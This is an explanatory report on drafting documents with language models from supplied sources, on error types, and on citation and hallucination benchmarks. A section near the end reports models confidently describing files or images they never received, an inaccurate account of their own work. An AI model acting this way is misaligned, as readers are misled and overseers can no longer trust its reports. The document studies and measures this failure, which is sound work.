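# Drafting with language models from supplied sources, and checking what they write

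## Drafting from sources and the kinds of checking

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, in reply to a request. People use these models to draft reports, court filings, spreadsheets and software. A model writes a free-form draft only from what it learned in training, and a sourced draft from documents that a person supplies or a search program retrieves. Both kinds can contain errors, but readers can check a sourced draft against its documents.

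### How a model produces text

A model handles text in pieces, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training the model to predict what follows in very large amounts of text. Developers then train the model further, often on answers that people or programs have graded.

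OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the text used in the first stage of training is not labeled as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns that recur throughout the text, so a large model rarely gets them wrong. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can write a date in the correct format, inside a natural sentence, with no basis for choosing that day. A fluent sentence is therefore poor evidence that the date in it is right.

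*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, proves that a model fitted closely to its training text will generally make some errors even if that text contains none. The paper rejects the explanation that models make these errors because they write one word at a time, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. For facts without a pattern, the error rate after the first stage of training should be roughly at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests, guessing a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores better on average than leaving the answer blank.

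Supplying documents changes the text from which the model computes its probabilities. If that text includes a company's accounts, the figures in them become likely continuations. The model still generates text in the same way, so it can copy a figure from the wrong row or add something the accounts don't contain. The next section gives researchers' measurements of how much sources help.

### One brief, drafted twice

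Suppose an investment committee wants a one-page brief on three technology companies. The committee wants to know whether spending on property and equipment is growing faster than revenue. The specification, a written statement of what the document must do, requires each company's revenue, research and development (R&D) expense, and purchases of property and equipment in its latest fiscal year.

The sources are the annual reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft filed in 2026 on Form 10-K, the standard annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The figures that matter, in millions of dollars, are these:

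| | Alphabet | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year ended | December 31, 2025 | December 31, 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
| Revenue | 402,836 | 716,924 | 331,839 |
| Revenue, year before | 350,018 | 637,959 | 281,724 |
| R&D expense | 61,087 | no such line | 35,562 |
| Purchases of property and equipment | 91,447 | 131,819 | 115,948 |
| Purchases, year before | 52,535 | 82,999 | 64,551 |
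| Order of the columns in the filing | oldest year first | oldest year first | newest year first |

In a free-form draft, a model whose training text ends in mid-2025 has no full-year figure for 2025 to draw on. It may decline to answer, or it may write a page that puts Alphabet's latest purchases at $52.5 billion, which is the figure for 2024, or at a round number near what analysts were expecting. Either version would read well, but the committee's staff would have to look up every figure from scratch because the page holds no reliable record of where any of them came from. Any references the model adds are produced in the same way as the rest of the text and may also be wrong.

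For the sourced draft, the model is given the three filings and told to cite a page for every figure. It writes, "Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on property and equipment in 2025, up 74 percent from 2024." That sentence contains two claims, where a claim is one statement that can be true or false on its own. A passage supports a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must accept every detail of the claim. Alphabet's cash-flow statement supports the $91.4 billion directly. The 74 percent does not appear there, so its support is two figures and a calculation, in which the checker divides 91,447 by 52,535. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out an early procedure for making such judgements, called "Attributable to Identified Sources".

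Researchers call agreement with the supplied source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality, a distinction that *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) lays out. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. A checker who compares the answer with the source should still flag it, because somebody needs to find out that the source is wrong. If a draft faithfully copies a mistake in its source, the comparison won't reveal it.

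Much of this literature calls both sorts of error "hallucinations". *HalluLens* (2025), for instance, calls a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the supplied text, and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data and the supplied text can neither support nor refute it.

### The stages of the workflow

The choice of source documents, made before drafting begins, limits what every later check can find. If the folder holds Microsoft's filing for the previous year instead of the current one, the draft will give revenue of $281.7 billion, and every comparison with the folder will confirm it. Even when the company and year are right, a figure may depend on which filing it comes from. Microsoft notes that it has recast some earlier amounts in its cash-flow statements, so the 2025 cash-flow figures in the new filing may differ from those in the old one.

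Next the model writes the draft, ideally recording which passage each claim rests on. Then the checks begin, with the cheapest first.

Validators are programs that accept or reject output by a fixed rule. For the brief, one validator might reject any draft longer than a page, another might reject any figure without a page reference, and a third might reject any figure that appears in neither the filings nor a list of calculated values. A validator that requires an exact match compares the draft with the source, but only character by character. The third validator would therefore accept the number 61,087 anywhere in the brief, including in a sentence about Microsoft.

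Code can be checked automatically in two more ways. Suppose the percentages in the brief come from a short script that the model also wrote. A linter scans the script, without running it, for listed patterns of error, such as a value that is computed but never used. Linters also exist for prose. A test runs the script on chosen inputs, say 91,447 and 52,535, and compares the result with the expected 74 percent. The test compares the code with a specification, because a person or another program has decided the right answer beforehand.

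After the programs have run, a checking model, which is a language model, looks for errors in the draft. It may be given one claim and one passage and asked whether the passage supports the claim. This compares the claim with the source by meaning, which no exact-match rule can do. The checking model can be the same model that wrote the draft, started in a fresh session. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a guide to programming with the company's Claude models, recommends running tests and builds throughout the task, then doing a final check in a fresh session, all before an engineer looks at the code. Otherwise, the assumptions that produced the code would influence the model's judgment of it.

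Two quantities describe any of these checks: the catch rate, which is the share of errors it finds, and the number of false alarms, which are correct items it marks as wrong. A check that flags every sentence has a perfect catch rate, but it is useless because it also flags every correct sentence.

Human review can mean either proofreading or source checking. Proofreading here means reading the draft for errors without going back to its sources, although in traditional publishing a proofreader compared typeset pages with the author's manuscript. The proofreader compares the draft with what she already knows about English, the rough size of these companies, and what the committee asked for. In a source check, the reviewer opens Alphabet's filing at the cited page, finds the row and column, and compares the claim with the passage. Proofreading a page of prose takes a few minutes, but a source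 check of the same page, with a dozen figures from three long filings, can take an hour. People call both "review", and a reviewer's signature does not show which one took place. The same ambiguity exists in software teams, which usually review a proposed change to a code base in a pull request before anyone merges it. The reviewer may either read the change through or compare it with the specification.

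Release is when somebody hands the work over and takes responsibility for it. At this stage, someone compares the finished version with the record of checks. If an editor rewrote a sentence after the source check, nobody has checked the new wording. Some institutions impose formal duties at release. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a model rule that New York judges may adopt, requiring anyone who files a document written with AI to "carefully review" it and make sure that it contains no fictitious cases or statutes. By signing, the filer certifies that the review happened. Any error still in the work at release is an escaped error.

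### Six kinds of error

Any proofreader can see spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but the errors that do the most harm in a sourced draft usually leave the prose intact.

An invented source is a reference to something that does not exist. The brief could easily lead to one, because the specification asks for Amazon's R&D expense and Amazon's filing has no such line. The draft might supply a figure and credit it to "Amazon.com, Supplemental Schedule of Research Expenditure, March 2026", a title made up for this example. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how invented academic references pair real journals with titles that never appeared in them, or combine surnames from the right field into author lists that match no paper. Because each part of such a reference is plausible, a proofreader can't tell that the source doesn't exist without looking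 it up. The SEC's index entry for Alphabet's report, *Form 10-K* (2026), for example, gives a filing date of February 5, 2026, and an accession number, which identifies the filing. If a draft may cite only three documents, a validator can reject a reference to any other.

The same gap can lead a draft to cite a real source that does not support the claim. Suppose the draft reads, "Amazon spent $108.5 billion on research and development in 2025", and cites the 10-K. The filing exists and contains that number, but the number belongs to a line named "Technology and infrastructure". According to Amazon's notes, this line combines the pay of research and development staff with the cost of servers, networking equipment and data centers, including rent and utilities. A reader who knows Amazon's accounts might be suspicious of the figure, but anyone else would have to read the notes to find the error.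 *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of biomedical research questions for testing AI agents, audits citations by checking first whether the cited work exists and then whether it supports the claim.

A wrong value is a different fault, because the source contains the right figure but the draft gives another. Alphabet and Amazon put the latest year in the last column, and Microsoft puts it in the first. A model that always takes the last column will report Microsoft's fiscal 2024 spending on property and equipment, $44.5 billion, instead of the correct figure, $115.9 billion. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on papers written by AI research agents, describes this kind of error as a real number in the wrong place, such as the result of a single run reported as an average over several. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes fabricated values, which have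 no source, from substituted values, which come from the wrong record. The distinction helps with repairs, since a substituted value points to a fault in how the model found the figure.

Definitions can mislead in the same way as columns. In its earnings release, Amazon reports that purchases of property and equipment rose by $50.7 billion in 2025, while its cash-flow statement gives a rise of $48.8 billion. Both are correct, because the release subtracts what Amazon received from sales of property and from incentives, which came to $5.3 billion in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. If the brief reports gross purchases, $50.7 billion is the wrong figure, even though it comes from Amazon's own release. Readers can detect errors like these from the draft alone only when they conflict with something else in it, as when the draft puts Microsoft's purchases at $44.5 billion and also at 35 percent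 of its revenue.

Sometimes a model adds an unsupported detail to an otherwise sound claim. The sentence "Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on property and equipment, mostly on chips for its Gemini models" goes beyond its source, because the cash-flow statement gives only the total. The detail about chips may still be true. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test collection for detecting unsupported text, lists purposes and causal explanations among the typical additions. It puts statements that exaggerate their source in a separate category. "All three companies nearly doubled their spending on property" would belong there, since the increases were 74, 59 and 80 percent. A proofreader may suspect the detail about chips because a cash-flow statement is an unlikely place to find it, but she has to check the statement to know whether it is there.

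An omission is an error in which something is missing from the draft. The brief might rank the companies by purchases as a share of revenue, with Microsoft at 34.9 percent, Alphabet at 22.7 and Amazon at 18.4, and leave out that Microsoft's year ends six months after the other two. Every figure is correct and supported, but the periods overlap only from July to December 2025. Because spending is rising so fast, the later period probably accounts for part of Microsoft's lead. A validator could have found this gap immediately if the specification had required each company's year-end. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, because nothing in a document points to what is absent from it. That is a little too strong as a general rule, but it holds for anything nobody thought to list, unless the reviewer already knows it.

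Comparing a draft with its sources may not reveal poor judgement about what matters. Suppose the brief opens by saying that Amazon has the largest revenue of the three, gives half the page to R&D, and mentions the growth in property spending only in its last line. All the claims are true and nothing is missing. But the committee asked whether that spending is growing faster than revenue, which grew by only 15 percent at Alphabet, 12 percent at Amazon and 18 percent at Microsoft. The brief should have opened with the answer to that question. This is the only one of the six kinds of error that a reader can see in full without opening the filings, as long as she knows what the committee has to decide.

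## How supplied sources change the errors in a draft

In most comparisons published in 2025 and 2026, a model made far fewer factual errors with documents or a search tool than without. The gain is largest for facts the model could not have learned in training, and it can disappear when the documents are poor or the model does not read them.

### The same model with and without sources

Search helps most with facts that changed after a model's training ended, such as the latest figures in the investment brief. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts, including athletes' transfers, quarterly revenues and changes to drug labels. They asked seven model configurations whether statements about these facts, some current and some out of date, were accurate. When the models gave a verdict from memory, it was right 46 to 58 percent of the time, about the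 same as guessing, compared with 77 to 94 percent when they used search.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) reports a similar test, using 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 37 percent correctly without search and 83 percent with it. These scores overstate the fall in errors because "not enough information" was counted as a wrong answer, and without search the model chose that option about half the time. Excluding those responses, errors fell from about 14 percent of questions to about 3 percent. Mistral Small hardly improved, from 39 to 42 percent, because it searched on only 39 of 191 questions. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly.

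Search also suits looking up entries in a published list. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. Search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score on lookup questions from 32.2 to 81.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points on the same questions, and its cost rose 538-fold.

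A report contains many claims, so tests on long answers are closer to the work described here. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The model had to cite a source for its factual claims, and a second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Outside programming, a checking model took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited work and read it. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the source did not support it. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate fell from 60.0 percent without search to 30.2 percent with it. The rate for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode fell from 53.8 to 38.2 percent.

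Those averages combine very different results. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's failure rate from 84.0 to 29.6 percent. On programming questions, where an answer counts as a failure if it uses packages or functions that don't exist, the rate rose slightly with search, from 25.7 to 29.0 percent. GPT-5.2 did no better on legal cases with search than without.

*PanCanBench* (2026), which tested models on questions about pancreatic cancer, found that search did not significantly improve the answers of either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answers written with search sometimes had new omissions. For example, one model described the phases of clinical trials correctly without search but left them out when it could search.

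In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) asked 18 medical experts to judge answers from two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Supplying passages from the medical literature lowered factual accuracy by up to 6 percent. The search program returned 16 passages per question. Only 22 percent of them were relevant, and more than half of the passages the models cited were irrelevant. On a separate set of exam questions, filtering out irrelevant passages and rewording the searches raised Llama's accuracy by 12 percent. A newer model may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages, but it still can't find support in sources that don't contain any.

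Models give outdated answers more often when they rely on search extracts without opening the pages. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Across the seven configurations, 6.4 percent of answers based only on short extracts from search results were out of date, compared with 1.3 percent when the model opened a page and cited it.

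Putting the page into the prompt removes that risk. Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated statements about athletes' clubs when it had to find the right page among search results, and none when the prompt included the page. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt. To see why, Walters and colleagues gave it a fact sheet naming a player's old club and a current page naming the new one. A model computes each word in a series of steps called layers, and researchers can estimate which candidate is most likely at each layer. In the failed cases, the new club was more likely at first in the upper layers, but the old club was more likely by the end. The current page therefore influenced the computation, but not enough to determine the answer. For the investment brief, these results favor putting the relevant pages of the three filings into the prompt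 over letting the model search for them.

### From invented references to real ones that do not support the claim

Search also changes which errors are left. *HalluHard* reports separately how often the reference was wrong (a reference failure) and how often the source did not support the claim (a content failure). One claim can fail in both ways. These are the rates on research questions, as percentages of claims:

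| | Reference failure | Content failure | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), no search | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures in both models. It removed 65 percent of Opus 4.5's content failures but only 30 percent of GPT-5.2's. The share of GPT-5.2's failed claims that had a bad reference fell from 37 percent without search to 12 percent with it. In nearly all the remaining failures, the source was real and correctly described but did not support the claim.

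One failed claim was that SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, and the authors and year are right, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A program can detect a dead link or an invented title, but a person or a checking model has to read the paper to find this error.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models get titles right more often than contents because titles appear in many places online, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. Many papers are also available mainly as PDF files, which the tested models could not open from a search result. The two models' failure rates may differ partly because they cited different kinds of sources. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT cited more research papers, so Claude's lower failure rate does not necessarily mean it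 reads difficult sources more accurately.

### Citation accuracy in deep-research reports

A deep-research agent runs many searches and then writes a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents. A program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. If several uncited sentences came before a citation, the program assigned the citation to all of them.

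Each pair then went through three tests. The first checked whether the link returned a page. In the second, a checking model read up to 5,000 characters of the page and judged whether it was about the same topic as the sentence. In the third, a checking model judged whether the page supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed the third test if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention the fact, or if the checking model was unsure. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the verdicts by hand to calibrate the checking model.

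Among the 11 proprietary models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were relevant. The share of supported sentences was much lower, from 39 percent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.4, practically every link worked and 94 percent of pages were relevant, but only 48 percent of sentences were supported. Someone who clicked through its citations to see whether they looked right would almost always be satisfied, and would miss most of the unsupported sentences unless she looked for the specific fact on the cited page.

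Letting the models search more made support worse. When the researchers raised the maximum number of tool calls (individual searches or page requests) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the third test fell from 79 to 17 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58 percent. The paper's headline drop of about 42 percent is the average of these falls, 62 and 22 percentage points, and describes neither model well. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout for both models.

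Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages to combine mixes up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from other effects of a longer search. An agent with 150 calls may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The scores at two calls may also be based on few citations.

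### Why benchmarks report different rates

Benchmarks disagree partly about what counts as a failure. Walters and colleagues count a citation as unfaithful only if the page contradicts the answer, and they find this in 1.0 to 9.4 percent of answers. The unsupported detail about Gemini chips in the investment brief would fail the support test in *Cited but Not Verified*, but it would not count as unfaithful under Walters and colleagues' rule because Alphabet's cash-flow statement doesn't contradict it.

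Error rates also depend on the unit counted, and are higher when counted by task or response than by claim. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with 20 claims has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one error. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of web-searching agents, counts the share of tasks with at least one wrong attribution or unsupported answer. The rate was 23 percent for OpenAI Deep Research, the best system, and at least 50 percent for the others. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) put questions about a fixed set of documents to three commercial tools and found errors in 2 of 15 responses from Google's NotebookLM, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. These samples are too small to rank the tools with much confidence.

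The same reports can score differently on two measures of citation quality. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, scored AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, at 64.5 percent for citation recall and 87.6 percent for citation precision. Recall is the share of sentences needing a citation whose citations support them. Precision is the share of citations that are relevant to the sentences they accompany. A sentence that needs a citation but has none lowers recall without changing precision.

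| | Unit | What counts as an error | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and colleagues | answer | cited page contradicts the answer | 1.0–9.4 |
| Onweller and colleagues, proprietary models | sentence and citation | cited page contradicts or does not support the sentence | 23–61 |
| *Not Wrong, But Untrue* | response | any hallucination | 13–40 |
| *Mind2Web 2* | task | wrong attribution or unsupported answer | 23 to at least 50 |

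The choice of questions can matter more than any of this. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 family models, even without search, make errors in only about 1 percent of claims on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics. On *HalluHard*, which favors obscure facts, GPT-5 failed 71.8 percent of the time. A figure such as "95 percent citation accuracy" therefore tells a buyer very little unless she also knows which questions were asked, what unit was scored and what counted as a failure.

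### Drafting from a single transcript

Medical note-taking products, often called AI scribes, have a simpler task than research agents. They draft a clinical note from one conversation, without searching for sources or citing references, so they do not risk inventing any. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial products and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were British recordings with actors as patients, American clinical encounters and 40 scripts the researchers wrote.

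Claude Opus 5 checked the notes in twelve passes. Eleven each looked for a particular kind of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then read the full note and transcript for each candidate, with instructions to refute it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent of the notes. They probably represent about 265 distinct errors, because several passes could report the same one.

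A third of the findings were incorrect details, such as a paracetamol dose that was half what the clinician had specified. Another 29 percent were additions. Two products added physical examinations to the notes of telephone consultations. When a patient's name was inaudible on one recording, the note gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Omissions made up 23 percent, including allergies the clinician had asked about and diagnoses the patient had been told.

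Fox and colleagues call the rate a floor because both stages of their procedure could only lower the count. An error that none of the twelve passes proposed could not be counted, and the panel rejected roughly nine in ten of the candidates it saw. Clinicians' checks support this reading. One author, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 surviving findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The researchers also mixed in some candidates that the panel had rejected, and the two clinicians judged all of them to be genuine errors. The paper acknowledges that clinicians may tend to accept whatever a checker flags.

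The measured error rate depends heavily on how strict the panel is. On a sample of the candidates, the same model confirmed 9.3 percent under the strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained an error. The lower figure also applies only to the test conditions, in which none of the products had access to a patient record. In a hospital, that record would often supply the name and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8 percent.

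### Where errors enter a research system

A scribe's note has one source, but the material in a research agent's report may be summarized several times before anyone reads it. Many research systems divide the work among agents, each a model with its own instructions. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher combines the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Some systems add a reporter that drafts the chapters.

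Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source systems of this type. They took sentences from each agent's output and used a model to check them against that agent's input. A sentence failed if the input did not support it, or if it lost the citations needed to trace it back. People given the same task agreed with the model's exact verdict on 76 percent of 50 sentences, so the figures below are approximate. They show the percentage of sampled outputs with a mistake.

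| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, verbatim extracts | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. Searcher summaries in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit each cover a single page, while those in AI-Q combine all the pages returned by a search and have a far higher mistake rate. The systems use different models, which may explain some of the difference, but within AI-Q, the mistake rate is also much higher for combined summaries than for single-document extracts.

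The researchers traced errors in the final reports back to the agent that introduced them. In AI-Q, 84.7 percent came from the orchestrator, even though its researcher agent made mistakes more than twice as often. The orchestrator writes the final report, while much of what a researcher agent writes never reaches it. In about 70 percent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors, the sentence agreed with its input, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the input had no citation to begin with. In MS-Agent, some final reports cited the internal numbers of the reporter's notes instead of the original pages.

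In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every stage, unsupported statements accounted for 95 percent of final-report errors. A typical one was a precise statistic attached to a real source that did not contain it. In other cases across the systems, an early agent made up a claim and later agents copied it accurately. The research notes contain the same made-up claim, so the checker has to compare the report with the original page to find the error.

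Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages those notes cited, so the orchestrator worked from the original wording. This raised citation recall from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent, with no noticeable loss in the quality of the reports. The second told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, which raised recall by almost as much and precision by less. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Still, both changes are easy to make, and the first also gives a human checker the original passages to compare with the report.

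## Preparing the sources and tying each claim to a passage

A reviewer can check a claim quickly if the supporting passage is attached. Most of the work of linking claims to passages happens before the model starts drafting. Someone chooses and dates the sources, decides how to treat conflicts between them, and makes sure the files reach the model. The model then copies out passages, a program searches the files for them, and the model writes the draft from the passages the program found.

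### Choosing and dating the sources

For the investment brief, the source list needs one line per file, giving the company, form, period covered, filing date and download date. The period matters because Alphabet's and Microsoft's fiscal years end six months apart, which the label "10-K, 2026" doesn't show. Companies sometimes amend an annual report after filing it, so someone should look for a later version before drafting starts.

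Checking a draft against its sources may not reveal that a source is outdated. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models support medical answers with quotations from four American clinical guidelines. The guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease dates from 2019, and the others date from 2025 and 2026. A model could quote the 2019 text perfectly and still give advice that has since changed. The paper acknowledges this limit, and only the person who chooses the sources can do much about it.

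### Handling conflicts between sources

Some figures seem to conflict because they use different definitions, such as Amazon's two figures for the rise in its property spending. To settle these cases, the writer can set a rule before drafting that spending means gross purchases from the cash-flow statement. Microsoft recast its figures, so a second rule should take both years' spending from the new filing. Otherwise, the growth rate would mix two ways of counting.

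When sources really disagree, the draft should give both versions and cite the source of each, but models often don't. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, tested two ways of summarizing 245 news stories, each covered by about ten articles. Claude Opus 4.8, writing a cited summary in one step, reported both sides of only 18 percent of the conflicts that annotators had marked, and usually gave a single version. Guan's system, which uses the same model in separate steps, reported both sides of 61 percent.

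In one set of articles about a drug recall, the company blamed an impurity on an outside solvent supplier, while federal investigators traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. The one-step summary mentioned only the supplier. Guan's system caught the conflict because it pairs claims from different articles and uses a model to judge whether they contradict each other. It still missed about two conflicts in five, so someone should compare the most important figures by hand, which for the brief are the twelve figures for revenue and property purchases.

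### Whole documents or retrieved passages

If the files fit in the prompt, supplying them whole avoids the risk that a search program leaves out the page that matters. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, measured that risk on five collections of 500 questions, each paired with a document. They compared GPT-4o's answer from the full text with its answer from only the parts a search program ranked most relevant. Depending on the collection, the two answers agreed in 49 to 78 percent of cases when those parts made up 10 percent of the text, and in 9 to 23 percent when they made up 1 percent. The disagreements show that the search program left out text that had affected the answer, though the new answer wasn't necessarily worse.

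A model can often select passages better than a conventional search program. Zhang and colleagues wrote each question from a known section of a guideline, so they could count how often each method returned that section. A keyword search returned it in the top ten results for 80.6 percent of questions, and a search by similarity of meaning did so for 89.2 percent. Claude Sonnet 5, choosing from short summaries of the sections, included it for 93.2 percent while returning only about four sections. The true failure rate may be lower than the remaining 7 percent, because another section sometimes contains the same information.

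Long inputs cost more, and Lin and colleagues warn that errors are especially likely with them. The brief needs only a few statements from each filing, so a person can supply just those pages in full, with their headings, units and notes.

Tables need extra care, because converting a filing to plain text can separate the labels from the figures. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o transcribe the guidelines' tables and charts. A quotation from a table therefore counted as accurate if it matched the transcription, even if the transcription was wrong. Anyone who uses a model to transcribe tables should compare the transcriptions with the originals before checking quotations against them.

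### Confirming that the model received the files

A model can write about a file it never received. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Claude, lists several causes. An upload fails, a scanned PDF contains no readable text, software cuts the file off at a length limit, or a link leads to a login page. The request still mentions a document, so the model can write a plausible account of it from the file name and what such documents usually contain.

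The essay cites a test of OpenAI's o3 model that OpenAI reported in its 2025 announcement of GPT-5. OpenAI removed all the images from the prompts of CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. In its system card for GPT-5, a safety report on the model, OpenAI explains that it had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task.

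The next models did worse. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 88.8 percent of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, and 54 percent when the format was looser. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about 34 percent of the time in both cases. These figures count any attempt to answer, whereas the GPT-5 card counted responses classed as deceptive, so the two cards are not strictly comparable. But OpenAI measured GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the same way, so the decline between them is clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives no result for this test among its baseline safety evaluations.

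*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, describes a similar Anthropic test of 500 prompts with missing material, such as an absent attachment. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8 percent and Claude Mythos 93.8 percent, where 100 would mean the model never invented the missing material. Even at those rates, someone who regularly drafts from files will eventually get a description of a file the model never received.

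The precautions take little effort. A program can count the pages and characters in the text sent to the model and compare them with the original files. The user can then ask the model a question about each file that it could not answer from memory or by guessing, such as one about an obscure figure in the last few notes. A question about the end of the file also shows whether software has cut it short. The output format should allow "file missing" or "not found" as an answer, because GPT-5.2 did much worse when the format did not allow such an answer.

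### Copying the quotation before writing the sentence

Guan's method makes the model find its evidence before it composes. The steps are:

1. A model reads one document at a time and breaks it into single claims. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "the company" with the company's name.
2. For each claim, the model copies the words that justify it and names the document they come from.
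3. A program searches the document for those words. It looks for an exact match first, then ignores differences in case, spacing and punctuation and accepts a sufficiently close match. It records the position of whatever it finds.
4. The program drops any claim whose quotation it cannot find.
5. A model composes the text from the remaining claims, without seeing the documents. It ends each sentence with the labels of the claims it used, and the program replaces the labels with the recorded passages.

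Before the last step, the system also merges claims that several documents share and selects the most important ones. After the system writes the text, a checking model compares each sentence with its passages.

Guan does not ask the model for character positions because models miscount them and sometimes give positions for passages that don't exist. These errors are expected because a model handles text in pieces of words and has no running count of characters. A wrong position also makes it hard to tell which passage the model used. A program can easily find a copied sentence, and if the model copied it badly, the failed search reveals the error.

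On 1,000 sets of news articles, the program found exact matches for 88 percent of quotations and approximate matches for another 9 percent, and it dropped the remaining 3 percent. In a sample of 300 claims, the quotation supported the claim 90 percent of the time. In about 12 percent of claims, the model introduced an error, such as a wrong name, date or place, when making the claim stand alone. The program also matched 4 percent of quotations to the wrong occurrence of the same words. This could happen more often in company filings, where several tables may use the same row label.

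Dropping unmatched claims reduces coverage only slightly if the model copies accurately. With Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model, the share without a match rose from 3 to roughly 10 percent. Other steps lose more material. The extracted claims included only 81 percent of the key facts in the reference summaries, and the finished summaries scored 0.60 for coverage, compared with 0.66 for one-step drafting. But coverage fell much further, from 0.66 to 0.49, when Guan ran the one-step summaries through the same final check, and the share of citations that supported their sentences rose only from 59 to 64 percent.

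A dropped claim becomes an omission, so the program should keep a list of dropped claims for a person to go through.

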